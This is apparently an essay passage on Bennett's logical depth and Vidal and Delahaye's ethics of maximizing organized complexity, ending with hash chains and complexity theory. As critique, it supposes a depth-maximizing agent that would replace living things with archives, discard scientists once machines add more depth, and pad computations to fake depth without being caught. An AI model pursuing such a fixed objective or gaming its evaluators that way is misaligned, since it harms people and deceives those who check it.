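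Logical depth can be estimated more closely in artificial worlds. *Organized Complexity* describes a method that the ecologist Cédric Gaucherel used to compare Darwinian evolution with a Lamarckian version, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire. The method is to find the shortest program that models the system, run it (several times if chance plays a part) and record how long it takes. The result approximates depth only if the program is close to the shortest. *Stochastic Process Turing Machines* (2024) proposes a variant called stochastic depth for natural systems that depend on chance, including evolution, societies and the human brain.

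### What copies add

Bennett's bottle also shows that depth does not add up like mass or energy. A bottle with one bacterium is much deeper than a bottle with none, but only slightly less deep than one full of that bacterium's descendants. By contrast, the bottle's free energy hardly changes when the first bacterium is added, but falls a great deal during the growth that follows.

To describe a trillion identical bacteria, we take the program for one and add a loop and the number of copies, which is 40 bits. The only extra running time is the time needed to print the copies. Some descendants will carry new mutations, but a program can include these as data and insert them quickly. A population's depth therefore lies mostly in what its members share. Szabo considers a cow about as deep as a condor, but one cow among a billion contributes far fewer deep bits of its own, so a depth maximizer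 that already had one cow would gain little from a herd.

Shared information isn't enough to make things deep. Bennett estimates that cells from opposite ends of a large organism have at least a hundred million bits in common, if only because both contain the same genome. But smashing a piece of glass also produces a lot of shared information, since the fragments have matching surfaces, as does copying random, meaningless DNA and stirring the solution. Both processes are quick, and their results aren't deep.

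Two species share the work of evolution until their lineages split. A serial machine has to run the later steps of both lineages in sequence, so the pair can be deeper than either species alone. *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* instead defines depth by parallel steps, counting any number of simultaneous operations as one step. By this definition, the pair is only about as deep as the deeper of the two.

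Parallel machines also reduce the depth of an organism. With enough processors, a computer could test all hundred billion chains in the example at once, so the search would take only as long as a single test. Steps must still happen in order when one adaptation is possible only because an earlier one succeeded. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) concludes that parallel depth can be large only in systems with embedded computation.

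### Living organisms and complete records

Depth is defined for strings, so we can measure an organism's depth only by encoding a complete record of it as a string. The organism has the same depth as that record, up to the choice of encoding, and being alive adds no depth. Bennett wanted a definition of this kind. He considered measuring complexity by what a thing can do, such as grow or reproduce, but rejected the idea because dead bodies, books and fossils also seem complex although they do nothing.

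*Organized Complexity* draws the same conclusion about a living body and one that has just died, because a dead person still has had a complex history. But that reason would still apply after the body had decayed. Asked about dead bacteria, Bennett answered that they are probably still deep at first, but shallow once they have decayed into carbon dioxide, water and so on. Their history is the same, but the evidence of it has disappeared. In his 2018 talk, Bennett also points out that something that appears to have a long history might be an unlikely thermal fluctuation. A bacterium that came together by chance a moment ago would be as deep as an identical one that evolved.

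Even a small part of an organism can preserve most of its depth. According to Bennett, a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's nontrivial history, and a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution. A genome doesn't record what happens to an individual. After Bennett's conference talk, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann remarked that a large amount of partly random information is added between the DNA and the adult human. The random part adds no depth, but learning might add some. The slow growth law limits that addition to at most the number of steps needed to simulate the person's life, and a sufficiently detailed brain scan would preserve it too.

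So a depth maximizer could replace the living world with an archive and lose very little depth. It would have a reason to keep organisms alive only if they kept adding depth faster than any other use of the same matter and energy, or if they preserved the record more reliably than a vault. Even a small archive might be enough. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside the conference hotel. He called it a worthless by-product of evolution, but said it was so implausible without evolution that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer.

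### Cosmic history as computation

In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal apply depth to big history, which treats everything since the Big Bang as one story of growing complexity. Researchers in this field usually measure complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a given mass in a given time. Delahaye and Vidal object that this measure leaves out what the energy accomplishes. A compact disc player, for example, does much less computation per unit of energy than a laptop.

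In Delahaye and Vidal's account, complexity grows when the universe computes, stores the results and builds further computations on them. Before life, the universe computed but had little or no memory, because one hydrogen atom or water molecule is like any other, regardless of its history. Results began to accumulate when life stored them in RNA and DNA. Nervous systems, language, writing and computers later added further kinds of memory. According to work by Robert Aunger that Delahaye and Vidal cite, the major transitions in cosmic history slowed down until life began and have sped up since.

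Bennett's comparison of the Sun with the Earth supports the emphasis on memory. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably soon erases details such as the positions of past sunspots. The Earth can preserve such details, so it can keep gaining logical depth. Bennett was less sure about Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries. He asked whether it contains evidence of a nontrivial history or is no different in kind from the spot of a century ago.

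Memory matters here only because it lets results accumulate, and genomes are just one kind of memory that does this. If computers come to accumulate results faster than organisms do, depth can keep growing without organisms. The account explains why life was a turning point, but it gives no reason to expect life to continue as the universe's depth increases.

### Dynamical depth

In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (2014), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the philosopher Spyridon Koutroufinis argue that measures such as logical depth miss what is distinctive about life. They group logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity and object that both rank a chaotic system above an ordered one. They are mistaken about logical depth, which is low for both systems. They also object that these measures characterize a description of a system without capturing how the system arose or how its parts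 act on one another. Depth does concern how a thing arose, if only by the most plausible route, but it does not measure what the parts are doing now. It also takes no account of function or meaning, as they point out.

An earlier draft, *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth* (Deacon and Koutroufinis, 2012), adds that even the physical measures of complexity capture only the results of the work that produced a system. They leave out the system's ability to use work to change itself in response to its surroundings, which distinguishes a frog from a complete record of the frog.

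Their alternative, dynamical depth, counts nested levels of organization. Systems on the lowest level merely run down, like a gas in a closed container or a clock with a wound spring. Systems on the next level form patterns while energy flows through them. A thin layer of oil heated from below forms hexagonal cells, which carry the heat away faster and vanish when the heating stops. Organisms are on the third level, where several pattern-forming processes maintain the conditions that the others need. Deacon's simplest model is the autogen, a set of molecules that catalyse one another's formation and produce a by-product that assembles into a shell around them. If the shell breaks, the reactions resume and form a new one, or sometimes two.

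Deacon and Koutroufinis put all existing computers on the lowest level of dynamical depth, because mechanical devices could in principle carry out the same operations. In a 2012 talk, *Dynamical Depth*, Deacon likewise denied that logical depth accounts for the difference between computers and brains. Dynamical depth ranks a living cell above both a record of that cell and a chip that has run for a trillion steps without a shortcut, which logical depth could not do. But it has only a few discrete levels, and an autogen, a capsule of molecules that keeps repairing its shell, is already on the third. An agent that maximizes dynamical depth therefore has a reason to make something alive, but little reason to prefer a condor to an autogen.

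## Vidal and Delahaye's ethics of organized complexity

*Universal Ethics*, by Vidal and Delahaye, makes the fullest published case for logical depth as an intrinsic value. Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist in Lille, wanted an ethics that any agent could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that gives a value to any object, alive or not. They argue that an ethics concerned only with people gives no basis for judging whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly discovered planet full of life. They propose to value organized complexity, which they measure by logical depth, so that an object is worth more the harder it would be to rebuild.

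### Why depth and not energy or meaning

Some earlier proposals for a universal ethics start from energy. Under thermoethics, agents should make the most of free energy and avoid waste. Another approach values a thing by its "emergy", the solar energy that went into making it. Vidal and Delahaye object that an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to make but isn't particularly complex. Energy rate density, the measure common in big history, fails on paintings because no energy flows through them, so their complexity and value would both be zero.

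Other proposals base ethics on information in the everyday sense of meaningful and true data. Vidal and Delahaye reject these because meaning is so hard to define that it would obscure any ethics built on it, and because it depends on minds that understand the data. Logical depth is purely mathematical and does not depend on anyone understanding the data, so it is universal. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a message from gibberish that took equally long to compute.

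Vidal and Delahaye are less careful about the measure itself. They define depth as the running time of the shortest program, which is Bennett's first, unstable definition, and they give the first million digits of π and the sequence of primes as examples of deep strings. But neither is very deep. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime, lists the primes in not much more time than it takes to print them. The abstract of *Universal Ethics* (2019) calls depth only "a first approximation" of what they are looking for.

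### Three imperatives

The ethics has three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, augment it, and recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it.

Preservation covers museums, endangered species and computer backups. It also covers theories without a present use, since non-Euclidean geometry had none until physicists needed it for relativity. Destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. Vidal and Delahaye add that preserving a thing's function can be enough. Hardly anyone misses Galileo's telescope design or computers with vacuum tubes, because newer devices do the same job better. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from valuing depth. A modern telescope can replace Galileo's without being a record of it, and a telescope's function has no bearing on its depth.

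The second imperative asks for new complexity, which has to build on earlier efforts because of the slow growth law.

The third imperative concerns the means. A mathematician who proves a theorem, or a composer who writes a piece, works at level 0. Publishing the result is level 1, because it makes the work less likely to be lost. Founding a library is level 2, and helping a government that collects taxes to build libraries is level 3. A library's alarm system has little depth of its own but is valuable at these higher levels. The Earth's climate is also valuable at these levels, because living things depend on it.

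### Five ways to add up depth

An agent that wants more depth has to decide how to count it across people, countries or planets. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components and list five possible goals. The table applies these goals to a made-up library that has room for two items, and gives depths in trillions of steps. The figures for the global rule assume a serial machine and unrelated texts whose computations share no steps.

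| Rule | What to maximize | Two copies of one book (10 each) | Two unrelated books (6 each) | A book and an unrelated leaflet (13 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Depth of everything taken together | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Additive | Sum of the separate depths | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Egalitarian | Depth of the shallowest component | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Elitist | Depth of the deepest component | 10 | 6 | 13 |
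| Product | Separate depths multiplied together | 100 | 36 | 13 |

Vidal and Delahaye use two identical books to distinguish the first two rules. A second copy adds almost no depth, so the pair is about as deep as a single book, but the additive rule counts the same work twice.

In the example, duplicating a book ranks highest under three of the five rules. This is awkward for those rules because copying is quick. Under the additive rule, an agent could double the world's value by making copies, and the slow growth law would no longer limit how fast value can grow. The additive total also depends on how we divide things into components. If a human body is one component, it has the depth of one body, but if each cell is a component, the total counts the depth of the same genome trillions of times.

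Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among the rules. They reply that every ethics with a measure of value has to make this choice, including one that maximizes happiness. They are right about the choice between a total and a minimum. But two equally happy people have twice the happiness of one, so the global and additive rules agree for happiness. The two rules differ for depth because depth is not additive, and a defender of depth has to say which one applies.

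### People, species, art and science

According to Vidal and Delahaye, each human being is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, with a depth that is clearly very high even if nobody can measure it. They conclude that killing or hurting a person is bad because it damages this structure. Members of an endangered species deserve special care because they carry complexity that extinction would permanently destroy.

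The argument about species uses the global rule, which measures how much depth the world would lose, but the argument about people uses the depth of one person alone, most of which comes from evolution and is also present in billions of others. If we apply the global rule to people too, a death destroys only the depth that was unique to that person. This may still be a great deal, but nobody has shown that it is, and a detailed enough brain scan would reduce the loss to almost nothing. Depth also gives little reason to object to an operation without anaesthetic, which may leave the same body behind as one with it, plus a vivid memory.

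Bennett included something like the global rule in his own version. He wrote, in the abstract of a talk on evidence, computation and ethics in the programme of the Simons Foundation's *Symposium on Evidence in the Natural Sciences* (2014), that a book, a DNA sequence or the whole biosphere is worth preserving if it contains "internal evidence, unavailable elsewhere, of a nontrivial causal history". This explains why the only manuscript of an ancient play matters more than one of a thousand reprints. Taken literally, though, the condition gives no value to either of two surviving manuscripts, since each contains the evidence that is in the other. It has to apply to the pair, because burning both would lose the play.

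Vidal and Delahaye say that we value a work of art in proportion to its structural richness and novelty, which artists create by elaborating (in effect, computing) new structures. Minimalist art is an obvious counterexample. They answer that its computational content may lie in the new relations it creates with the world. But almost any simple object that people admire has such relations, so it is hard to see what could count against the claim.

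Vidal and Delahaye also hold that the most important scientific theories are those that took the most effort. Depth seems to give the wrong ranking here. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism fit on a few lines, so a program that copies them out is only slightly longer than the shortest program that produces them, and the text is too short for its depth to mean much. A huge table of predictions calculated from the equations could be far deeper, but physicists value the equations more, partly because they are so short.

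### Genius, murder and tables of primes

Vidal and Delahaye concede that their ethics, strictly applied, would seem to value a genius more than an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because the alternative would cause serious social and political difficulties and because equality best serves democracy and the efficiency of society. They therefore defend equal rights as a means, which leaves people unequal in worth. Their defense also depends on empirical facts, since they accept that we should prefer totalitarian societies if these turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity, though they think democracies do better.

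They treat murder in a similar way. A murderer is a complex organism, but has destroyed another and may destroy more, so the first imperative alone doesn't settle what to do. Execution would destroy the murderer's complexity. The best solution protects both the murderer and society, as modern legal systems generally try to do. This is a reasonable result for a typical murder, but it requires an estimate of everything that follows from the act. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that killing a neighbour may or may not increase logical depth. Most people are confident that such a killing is wrong without forecasting its consequences.

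In the nineteenth century it made sense to calculate and keep tables of primes, but Vidal and Delahaye say we should now delete them to save space, because computers can generate primes quickly. The advice is good, but depth can't be the reason for it, since faster computing doesn't change the tables' depth.

### Where a history begins

Another question is when an object's history starts. For a person, it could be birth, the parents' births, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. Vidal and Delahaye answer only that emergy has the same problem, but Bennett's definition already settles the question, because the program starts on a blank machine and computes whatever part of the past helps to produce the object.

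Relative depth has the same problem, because we have to choose what information the program starts with. A newborn's genome taken alone may contain the results of billions of years of evolution. Given both parents' genomes, a short program can splice it together from a few dozen crossover points and several dozen new mutations, so its relative depth is tiny. An ethics based on what the world would lose needs relative depth, so its judgments depend almost entirely on the chosen starting point.

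In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (2022), the physician Ken Solis turns the same question into an objection. He argues that a microprocessor is complex by this measure only if we include the history of the people who made it, and that manufactured things could then all be more complex than their makers. Adding humanity's depth to the chip's gives only an upper limit, since the simplest history of the chip may leave out most of human life. Still, some artefacts could well be deeper than any one person. Bennett accepted a similar conclusion about the pull-tab of a beer can, but it is a strange result for an ethics meant to explain why people matter.

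### Acting on a value nobody can compute

Vidal and Delahaye answer the objection that depth is uncomputable by noting that Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, yet people approximate it for practical purposes such as filtering spam. However, the length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so finding a shorter program always improves the estimate. An estimate of depth can fall or rise as new programs are found. A faster program of nearly minimal length lowers it, but a new, much shorter program may disqualify all the fast ones and raise it again.

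Brown and Ventura, in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, describe how a charlatan can fake depth. A short program can waste an enormous number of steps before running a quick routine that prints the output. The output isn't deep, but it looks deep to anyone who doesn't know about the quick routine. Checking a claim of depth based on a 1,000-bit program would require running all of the roughly 2 × 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, each for as long as the original took. An agent rewarded for apparent depth could therefore pad its computations without being caught.

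### The objection they leave out

Vidal and Delahaye answer six anticipated misunderstandings about intentions, politics, applicability, taste, market prices and the case of a murderer. None concerns a long computation whose result is meaningless. They even cite the Bitcoin blockchain as an example in favour of depth. They come closest to the problem in saying that the effort behind a scientific theory must be "well-formed and well-informed". That condition would exclude a great deal of pointless work, but it isn't part of the definition of depth.

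The third imperative might supply an answer. Suppose a mathematical library and the output of an arbitrary computation are equally deep. An agent that promotes future complexity should prefer the library, because its readers will prove new theorems, while nobody can build anything on the arbitrary output. In practice, an agent with only a few computers would probably gain more depth in the long run by supporting education, science and chip manufacture than by immediately running its machines at full capacity.

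But the third imperative judges means by the depth they lead to, and the depth of pointless results counts as much as any other. The levels from the theorem to the tax-funded library therefore have an exact counterpart for pointless computations. At level 0 a machine runs an arbitrary computation for a year, and at level 1 someone stores the output safely. At level 2 a company builds a data centre for more such computations, and at level 3 a government raises taxes to pay for data centres. If meaning doesn't count at level 0, it can't count at the higher levels either. This ethics gives a reason to keep the scientists only as long as their work adds more depth than the machines that could replace them. Zenil likewise warns that humans may become irrelevant to this ethics if better and more efficient means of increasing depth exist.

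Requiring that later work use a result would not exclude a long chain of hashes, because each step uses the one before it. The requirement would have to specify use by someone who wants the result, and Vidal and Delahaye chose depth partly to avoid referring to such a person.

### Depth as a description of what people value

Vidal and Delahaye also make the weaker suggestion that depth may help explain what agents do value, even if it isn't what they ought to value. Zenil finds this more convincing, and thinks it may explain why people hoard things and why we may favour museums and space programmes over giving money to the poor.

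If the suggestion is meant as a description, it has to fit people's actual preferences. Vidal and Delahaye admit that many readers prefer an airport novel to a demanding one by a Nobel laureate, but say that someone who had to destroy the last copy of one of them might still save the laureate's. They may be right, but it is unclear that depth explains the choice. Both novels depend on the same evolution and the same language, so if these histories count toward depth, the two are almost equally deep. Any difference in depth would have to come from what each adds to the rest of literature, which nobody has measured.

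Solis gives counterexamples. A Christian cross and the Japanese flag are very simple, yet people are distressed when someone defiles them. People prize a Gutenberg Bible for its rarity and its place in history, which a modern reprint of the same text lacks. Solis thinks an alien who knew nothing of our culture would see a Raphael painting as a canvas with pigment on it. The alien might also find the evidence of a long history that the painting contains, but it would have no reason to hang the painting on a wall.

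Depth probably correlates with value among the things people keep, as it does among the tables they choose to calculate. A fair test would need deep things that nobody made for a purpose, and the planetary tables for a heavier Jupiter suggest that depth would not correlate with value there.

### Adding other standards to depth

Zenil, who thanks Vidal and Delahaye for "fruitful, and often heated, discussions", considers it an advantage that depth is uncomputable. Nobody can ever finish calculating it, so it gives a direction without a final goal. But he thinks it is a weak guide to action. A new child might add depth, but two people are not twice as deep as one, and a growing population could exhaust the resources on which future depth relies. Defenders can also claim that any act will increase depth in some unforeseeable way, which Zenil compares to religious appeals to a greater plan. He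 suggests that, unless human judgements of depth have some special standing, we would have to devote all human resources to calculating depth, which he identifies with the halting sequence.

Zenil therefore wants uncomputable principles for the long term and computable rules, such as reducing unnecessary suffering, for everyday decisions. The rule about suffering would forbid torturing an animal, a case where depth gives little guidance. Combining the two does not determine how much suffering a gain in depth could justify.

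Solis instead gives intrinsic value to complex systems, which he recognizes by features such as self-organization and many interacting parts without central control. Living things and ecosystems qualify, while books and symphonies have only instrumental value, through their meaning or rarity. A system must also be "net positive", which excludes smallpox. The stored output of a pointless computation has no intrinsic value, because it doesn't organize itself. Its rarity might still give it instrumental value, since Solis measures surprise by the improbability of a message and would assign 1,000 bits of surprise to a thousand coin flips. He would therefore have to rely on meaning to exclude such outputs.

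His main argument for intrinsic value is that without complex systems there would be no moral agents and hence no ethics. This shows that agents need complex systems, which is usually a reason to call the value of those systems instrumental. Solis (2025) has since developed the proposal into a book, *Complex-Information Theory*, whose account of value starts from agents.

Brown and Ventura work on computational creativity, the study of programs that produce things like music, jokes or, in their case, ethical systems and legal codes. They build on a 2021 paper in which Mondol and Brown treat logical depth as a sign of quality and count a work as novel if knowing other works of its kind hardly shortens its description. Some terrible legal codes would meet these standards. A code might contain long and difficult reasoning about situations that never arise, which makes it deep but useless. It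 might start from the premise that slavery is valid and summarize the resulting case law elegantly. Reversing every verdict about who owns disputed property would leave a code's complexity almost unchanged. Brown and Ventura conclude that each field needs its own standards, such as fairness for laws and funniness for jokes. One way to combine such standards with depth is to use depth only to choose among works that meet them.

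Vidal later criticized the kind of reasoning a depth maximizer would use. In *Universal Ethics*, he and Delahaye had called it possible and desirable for a utilitarian to maximize the growth of organized complexity. In *Ethics and Complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen object to theories that maximize one clear and unchanging measure of benefit, because goals can become irrelevant while an agent is still pursuing them. They add that evaluating every possible course of action would exhaust the computational resources of the universe. Their main example is the greatest happiness for the greatest number, and they cite the ethics of organized complexity only as part of the search for a universal ethics. But their objections also apply to maximizing depth, since a fixed formula for depth is no more adaptable than one for happiness and is harder to calculate.

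## A long chain of hashes

Vidal and Delahaye leave out the case of a long computation with a worthless result. Such a computation is easy to specify, and we can make one as long as we like using only a hash function. A hash function is a fixed, fast procedure that turns any input into a short random-looking string called a digest. The example here uses SHA-256, a US government standard with 256-bit digests. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, in no pattern that anyone has found.

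To build a hash chain, we take 256 zeros as the seed h₀ and hash each result to get the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁).

Nobody can split up the work, because computing the thousandth digest requires the 999th. *fast recursive sha256*, by voidxno, is code written mainly to compute such chains, for a blockchain that uses them as evidence that time has passed. In benchmarks of SHA-256 chains, one core of an Intel desktop processor at 6.0 GHz computes about 42.5 million hashes per second, and an ARM core at 2.4 GHz about 18.5 million. The speed rises in proportion to the clock rate, and extra memory makes no apparent difference. At the Intel rate, 2^40 hashes (about 1.1 trillion) take a little over seven hours.

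Which digests we keep determines whether those seven hours produce anything deep. Each hash takes a simple machine a fixed number of steps, so depth is easiest to count in hashes.

### Keeping one digest

Suppose we keep only the last digest, number 2^40. A program that recomputes it must contain a description of SHA-256, the seed and the number of repetitions, which together take, say, 5,000 bits. Another program contains the digest and prints it. That takes 256 bits, a few more to mark where the digest ends, and a short copying routine. The second program is much shorter and finishes almost at once, so the digest is shallow.

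Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the fastest program for any single finite output is always one that just prints it. An output can be deep only if this printing program is too long to count as near-minimal, and for a single digest, the printing program is the shortest program anyone knows.

The result would be different on a machine with SHA-256 built in. Some Intel and ARM processors have special instructions for it. The program for the chain might then need only 50 bits, about 200 fewer than the digest, and the digest would be deep at any significance level below about 200. The same is true of its depth relative to a description of SHA-256. But a machine with a particular hash function built in isn't a plain one, and 256 bits are far fewer than the few thousand that depth needs to be robust.

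### Keeping a thousand in a row

Now suppose we run the chain for another 999 steps and keep every digest from number 2^40 on. Together these digests form a string of 256,000 bits, so a program that prints it directly is about fifty times as long as the slow program that computes the chain. The slow program now seems to be the best explanation of the string.

However, a program can contain the first of the thousand digests and compute the rest from it. This program is only about 256 bits longer than the one that starts from the seed, and it needs 999 hashes instead of more than a trillion, which takes 24 microseconds on the Intel core. The string is therefore 2^40 hashes deep at s = 200, but only 999 hashes deep at s = 300, the level used for the million zeros and the million coin flips.

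Including just part of the first digest doesn't help. A program that included 226 of its 256 bits would have about a billion candidates for the other 30. Identifying the right one would take another 30 bits, which is as many as the program had saved.

By the standards of ordinary statistics, 256 bits are overwhelming evidence that somebody ran the chain. The string could have arisen quickly only if someone hit on the right starting value by luck, with a probability of about 10^−77. But a depth maximizer that had settled on s = 300 would get no credit for the wait, because a program can skip it with 256 extra bits. Waiting longer before keeping any digests wouldn't help, since the same number of bits is enough to skip a wait of 2^60 hashes.

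### Keeping a thousand far apart

To fix this, we spread the digests out, keeping number 2^40, number 2 × 2^40 and so on up to number 1,000 × 2^40. This takes one core about 300 days, and the result still fits in 32,000 bytes. Publishing every k-th digest of a chain is an established technique. *Proof of history* (Shoup, 2022) describes it in a critique of the Solana blockchain.

Each digest that a program contains now saves only one wait. Suppose it contains j of the thousand. It still has to compute the other 1,000 − j, and each of these lies 2^40 hashes beyond the one before it. The work left is therefore

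(1,000 − j) × 2^40 hashes,

whichever j digests the program contains. The most economical choice is the first j, because the program then needs only the number j to know where to resume. Each digest costs 256 bits, so j is about s/256. If no better shortcut exists, and apart from a few dozen bits of bookkeeping, the depth falls as follows.

| Significance level s | Digests the program can contain | Hashes left to compute | Time on one core |
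|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1,000 × 2^40 | 300 days |
| 10,000 | 39 | 961 × 2^40 | 288 days |
| 128,000 | 500 | 500 × 2^40 | 150 days |
| 250,000 | 976 | 24 × 2^40 | 7 days |
| 252,000 | 1,000 | none | printing time |

The last drop comes slightly early because a program that contains all the digests no longer needs the 5,000-bit description of SHA-256, which is about as long as twenty digests. For the same reason, a chain with fewer than about twenty widely spaced digests is shallow. Above that number, an agent can make the depth as robust as it likes by keeping more digests. If it keeps m digests from a run of T hashes, the depth at level s is roughly (1 − s/256m) × T. Keeping all T digests would be a mistake because the string would be so long that computing it would take little longer than printing it.

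By the slow growth law, a run of T steps from a shallow start can't produce much more than T steps of depth, and the spaced chain comes close to that limit. A depth maximizer with a million cores could run a chain on each, starting from the seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program for all of them would need only an extra loop, and on a serial machine their depths would add up.

On a parallel machine, separate chains take no longer than the longest one. A single chain keeps its full parallel depth at low significance levels because its steps must happen in order, unlike the blind trials of protein chains, which a parallel machine can run all at once. But its parallel depth falls much faster as s rises. A program that contains nine evenly spaced digests, about 2,300 bits, can compute the chain in ten simultaneous parts, which cuts the time from 300 days to 30. A program that contains every other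 digest, half the string, needs only seven hours.

### Why a shortcut seems unlikely

All these figures assume that nobody can reach a distant digest much faster than by hashing step by step. Some chains do have shortcuts. Suppose each step multiplies a number by a, adds b and keeps the last 32 binary digits. Two steps together have the same form, since they multiply by a² and add ab + b. The rule for two steps gives the rule for four, which gives the rule for eight, and forty doublings in all let us jump 2^40 steps at once. In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions*, Percival exploits this kind of structure against HEKS, a 1999 procedure meant to slow password guessing. No known description of two SHA-256 steps is simpler than doing one and then the other.

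Another shortcut would exist if the chain reached a digest it had already visited, because it would then repeat the same cycle forever. Iterating a random function on 256-bit values typically produces a repeat after about 2^128 steps. The spaced chain has only about 2^50 steps, so it should not repeat unless SHA-256 behaves very differently from a random function.

Shoup considers it "fairly safe to assume" that computing N links of a chain requires N hashes in sequence. Depth needs a somewhat stronger assumption, because a near-minimal program may contain s extra bits of any kind, including summaries of the chain that took centuries to compute. Percival proves a lemma that covers such programs. In it, one procedure studies a chain of N steps for as long as it likes and writes down as much data as M digests contain. A second procedure receives these data and must find a randomly chosen link,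 using M hashing units that work simultaneously. Percival proves that this takes at least N/(4M + 2) − ½ rounds on average. For the thousand-part chain and M = 10, this is about 24 × 2^40 rounds. The best obvious method, storing evenly spaced digests, takes about twice as long, and Percival thinks the true limit is close to that.

The lemma requires digests of more than 8 log N bits, so a chain this long would need digests of at least about 400 bits, not 256. A more serious limitation is that the lemma treats the hash function as a random oracle, a table of random values that one can only look up. The proof works because nobody can know an entry before looking it up. But such a table has no short description, and the spaced chain is deep only because SHA-256 has one. The lemma rules out clever ways of storing the chain, but not a shortcut in the formula for SHA-256.

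Many attacks on hash functions would not provide a shortcut through a long chain of hashes. For example, researchers can easily find two inputs with the same MD5 digest, but this doesn't let them jump ahead in an MD5 chain. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some deployed cryptography, but they named no algorithm. Other computations, such as the LCS35 time-lock puzzle, have a shortcut that only someone who knows a secret can use.

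### P and PSPACE

A general result in complexity theory could make the assumption false for hash chains of every kind. Complexity theory deals with inputs of unlimited length, so we have to imagine a family of hash functions with longer and longer digests. The problem is to decide whether a particular bit of digest number T is a 1. Writing down T takes only about log T bits, and running the chain takes little memory because each digest can overwrite the last. The problem therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input.

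The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P equalled PSPACE, some algorithm would compute any chosen bit of digest number T in polynomial time, however long the chain. We could run it once for each bit to get the whole digest. For n-bit digests, a chain of 2^(n/3) steps would then produce strings whose depth is at most a polynomial in n and the number of digests kept.

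Bennett saw the possibility that P equals PSPACE as an obstacle to showing that physical systems can become very deep. A system with N bits of memory can run for up to about 2^N steps before it must repeat itself, so in principle it could reach a state that deep. But if P equals PSPACE, a much quicker computation could predict the outcome of every such run.

For SHA-256 itself, the consequences would depend on how fast the algorithm was. The seed, the step count and the position of the bit take about 300 bits to write down. An algorithm that took n^5 steps on an input of n bits would need about 2.4 × 10^12 steps for each bit of output, roughly twice the number of links in a chain of 2^40. It would be useless for that chain but very useful for one of 2^80 links.

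Conversely, P ≠ PSPACE would not be enough to make hash chains deep. It would show that some computations with little memory have no polynomial shortcut, but hash chains might not be among them. Bennett points to a stronger belief, held by many complexity theorists, that some generators expand a short seed into a sequence that passes every polynomial-time test of randomness. He states that if such generators exist, computers with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs.

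By December 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals PSPACE. The class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, lies between the two, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. He believes that P ≠ NP, but sees no good approach to a proof and doesn't expect one in his lifetime. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, several of them in complexity theory. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being solved.

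OpenAI did disprove another widely used assumption about hard problems, the exponential-time hypothesis, in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own proof soon after. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis since 1999. Suppose a logical formula has n variables, with three in each clause, and the problem is to make it true by choosing true or false for each variable. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm replaces cn in the exponent with a multiple of n log log n/√log n.

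This result shows that experts can rely on a no-shortcut assumption for 27 years and be wrong. It doesn't shorten a hash chain, since searching through many possible assignments is a different task from following a single path. Such an error may also make little practical difference. For a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 1 (with logarithms to base 2), so, constants aside, the new formula gives no saving at that size. A shortcut for hash chains might likewise matter only for chains longer than anyone could run.

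### Strings whose depth is proved

Bennett's diagonal construction, which finds the first N-bit string that fast programs are unlikely to produce, needs no such assumption. But Bennett calls running it "utterly nonphysical". For N = 5,000, the memory alone would be on the order of 2^5,000 bits, while the estimate of 10^120 operations for the whole universe is only about 2^400.

Asking for less depth does not by itself give us a construction we can run. Consider the first 5,000-bit string that no program shorter than 2,500 bits prints within 2^40 steps. This description is short, and the string is certainly deep at significance levels up to about 2,500 minus the length of the description. But the obvious way to find the string is to run nearly 2^2,500 programs for 2^40 steps each. Lowering the time limit barely helps, because most of the computation comes from the number of programs.

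A hash chain is feasible because nobody checks whether other short programs could produce the same output faster. A depth maximizer that accepted only proven depth could use neither method, since checking those programs takes too much computation and the chain's depth is unproven. One that acted on probabilities would presumably choose the chain, as most cryptographers would bet heavily against a shortcut. It would also have a reason to use several unrelated hash functions, so that a shortcut discovered for one would not make its whole collection shallow.

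### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that many simple systems have no shortcut of this kind, so that the only way to learn their state after n steps is to go through the steps. He calls this computational irreducibility. His main examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A rule determines each cell's new colour from its old colour and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules.

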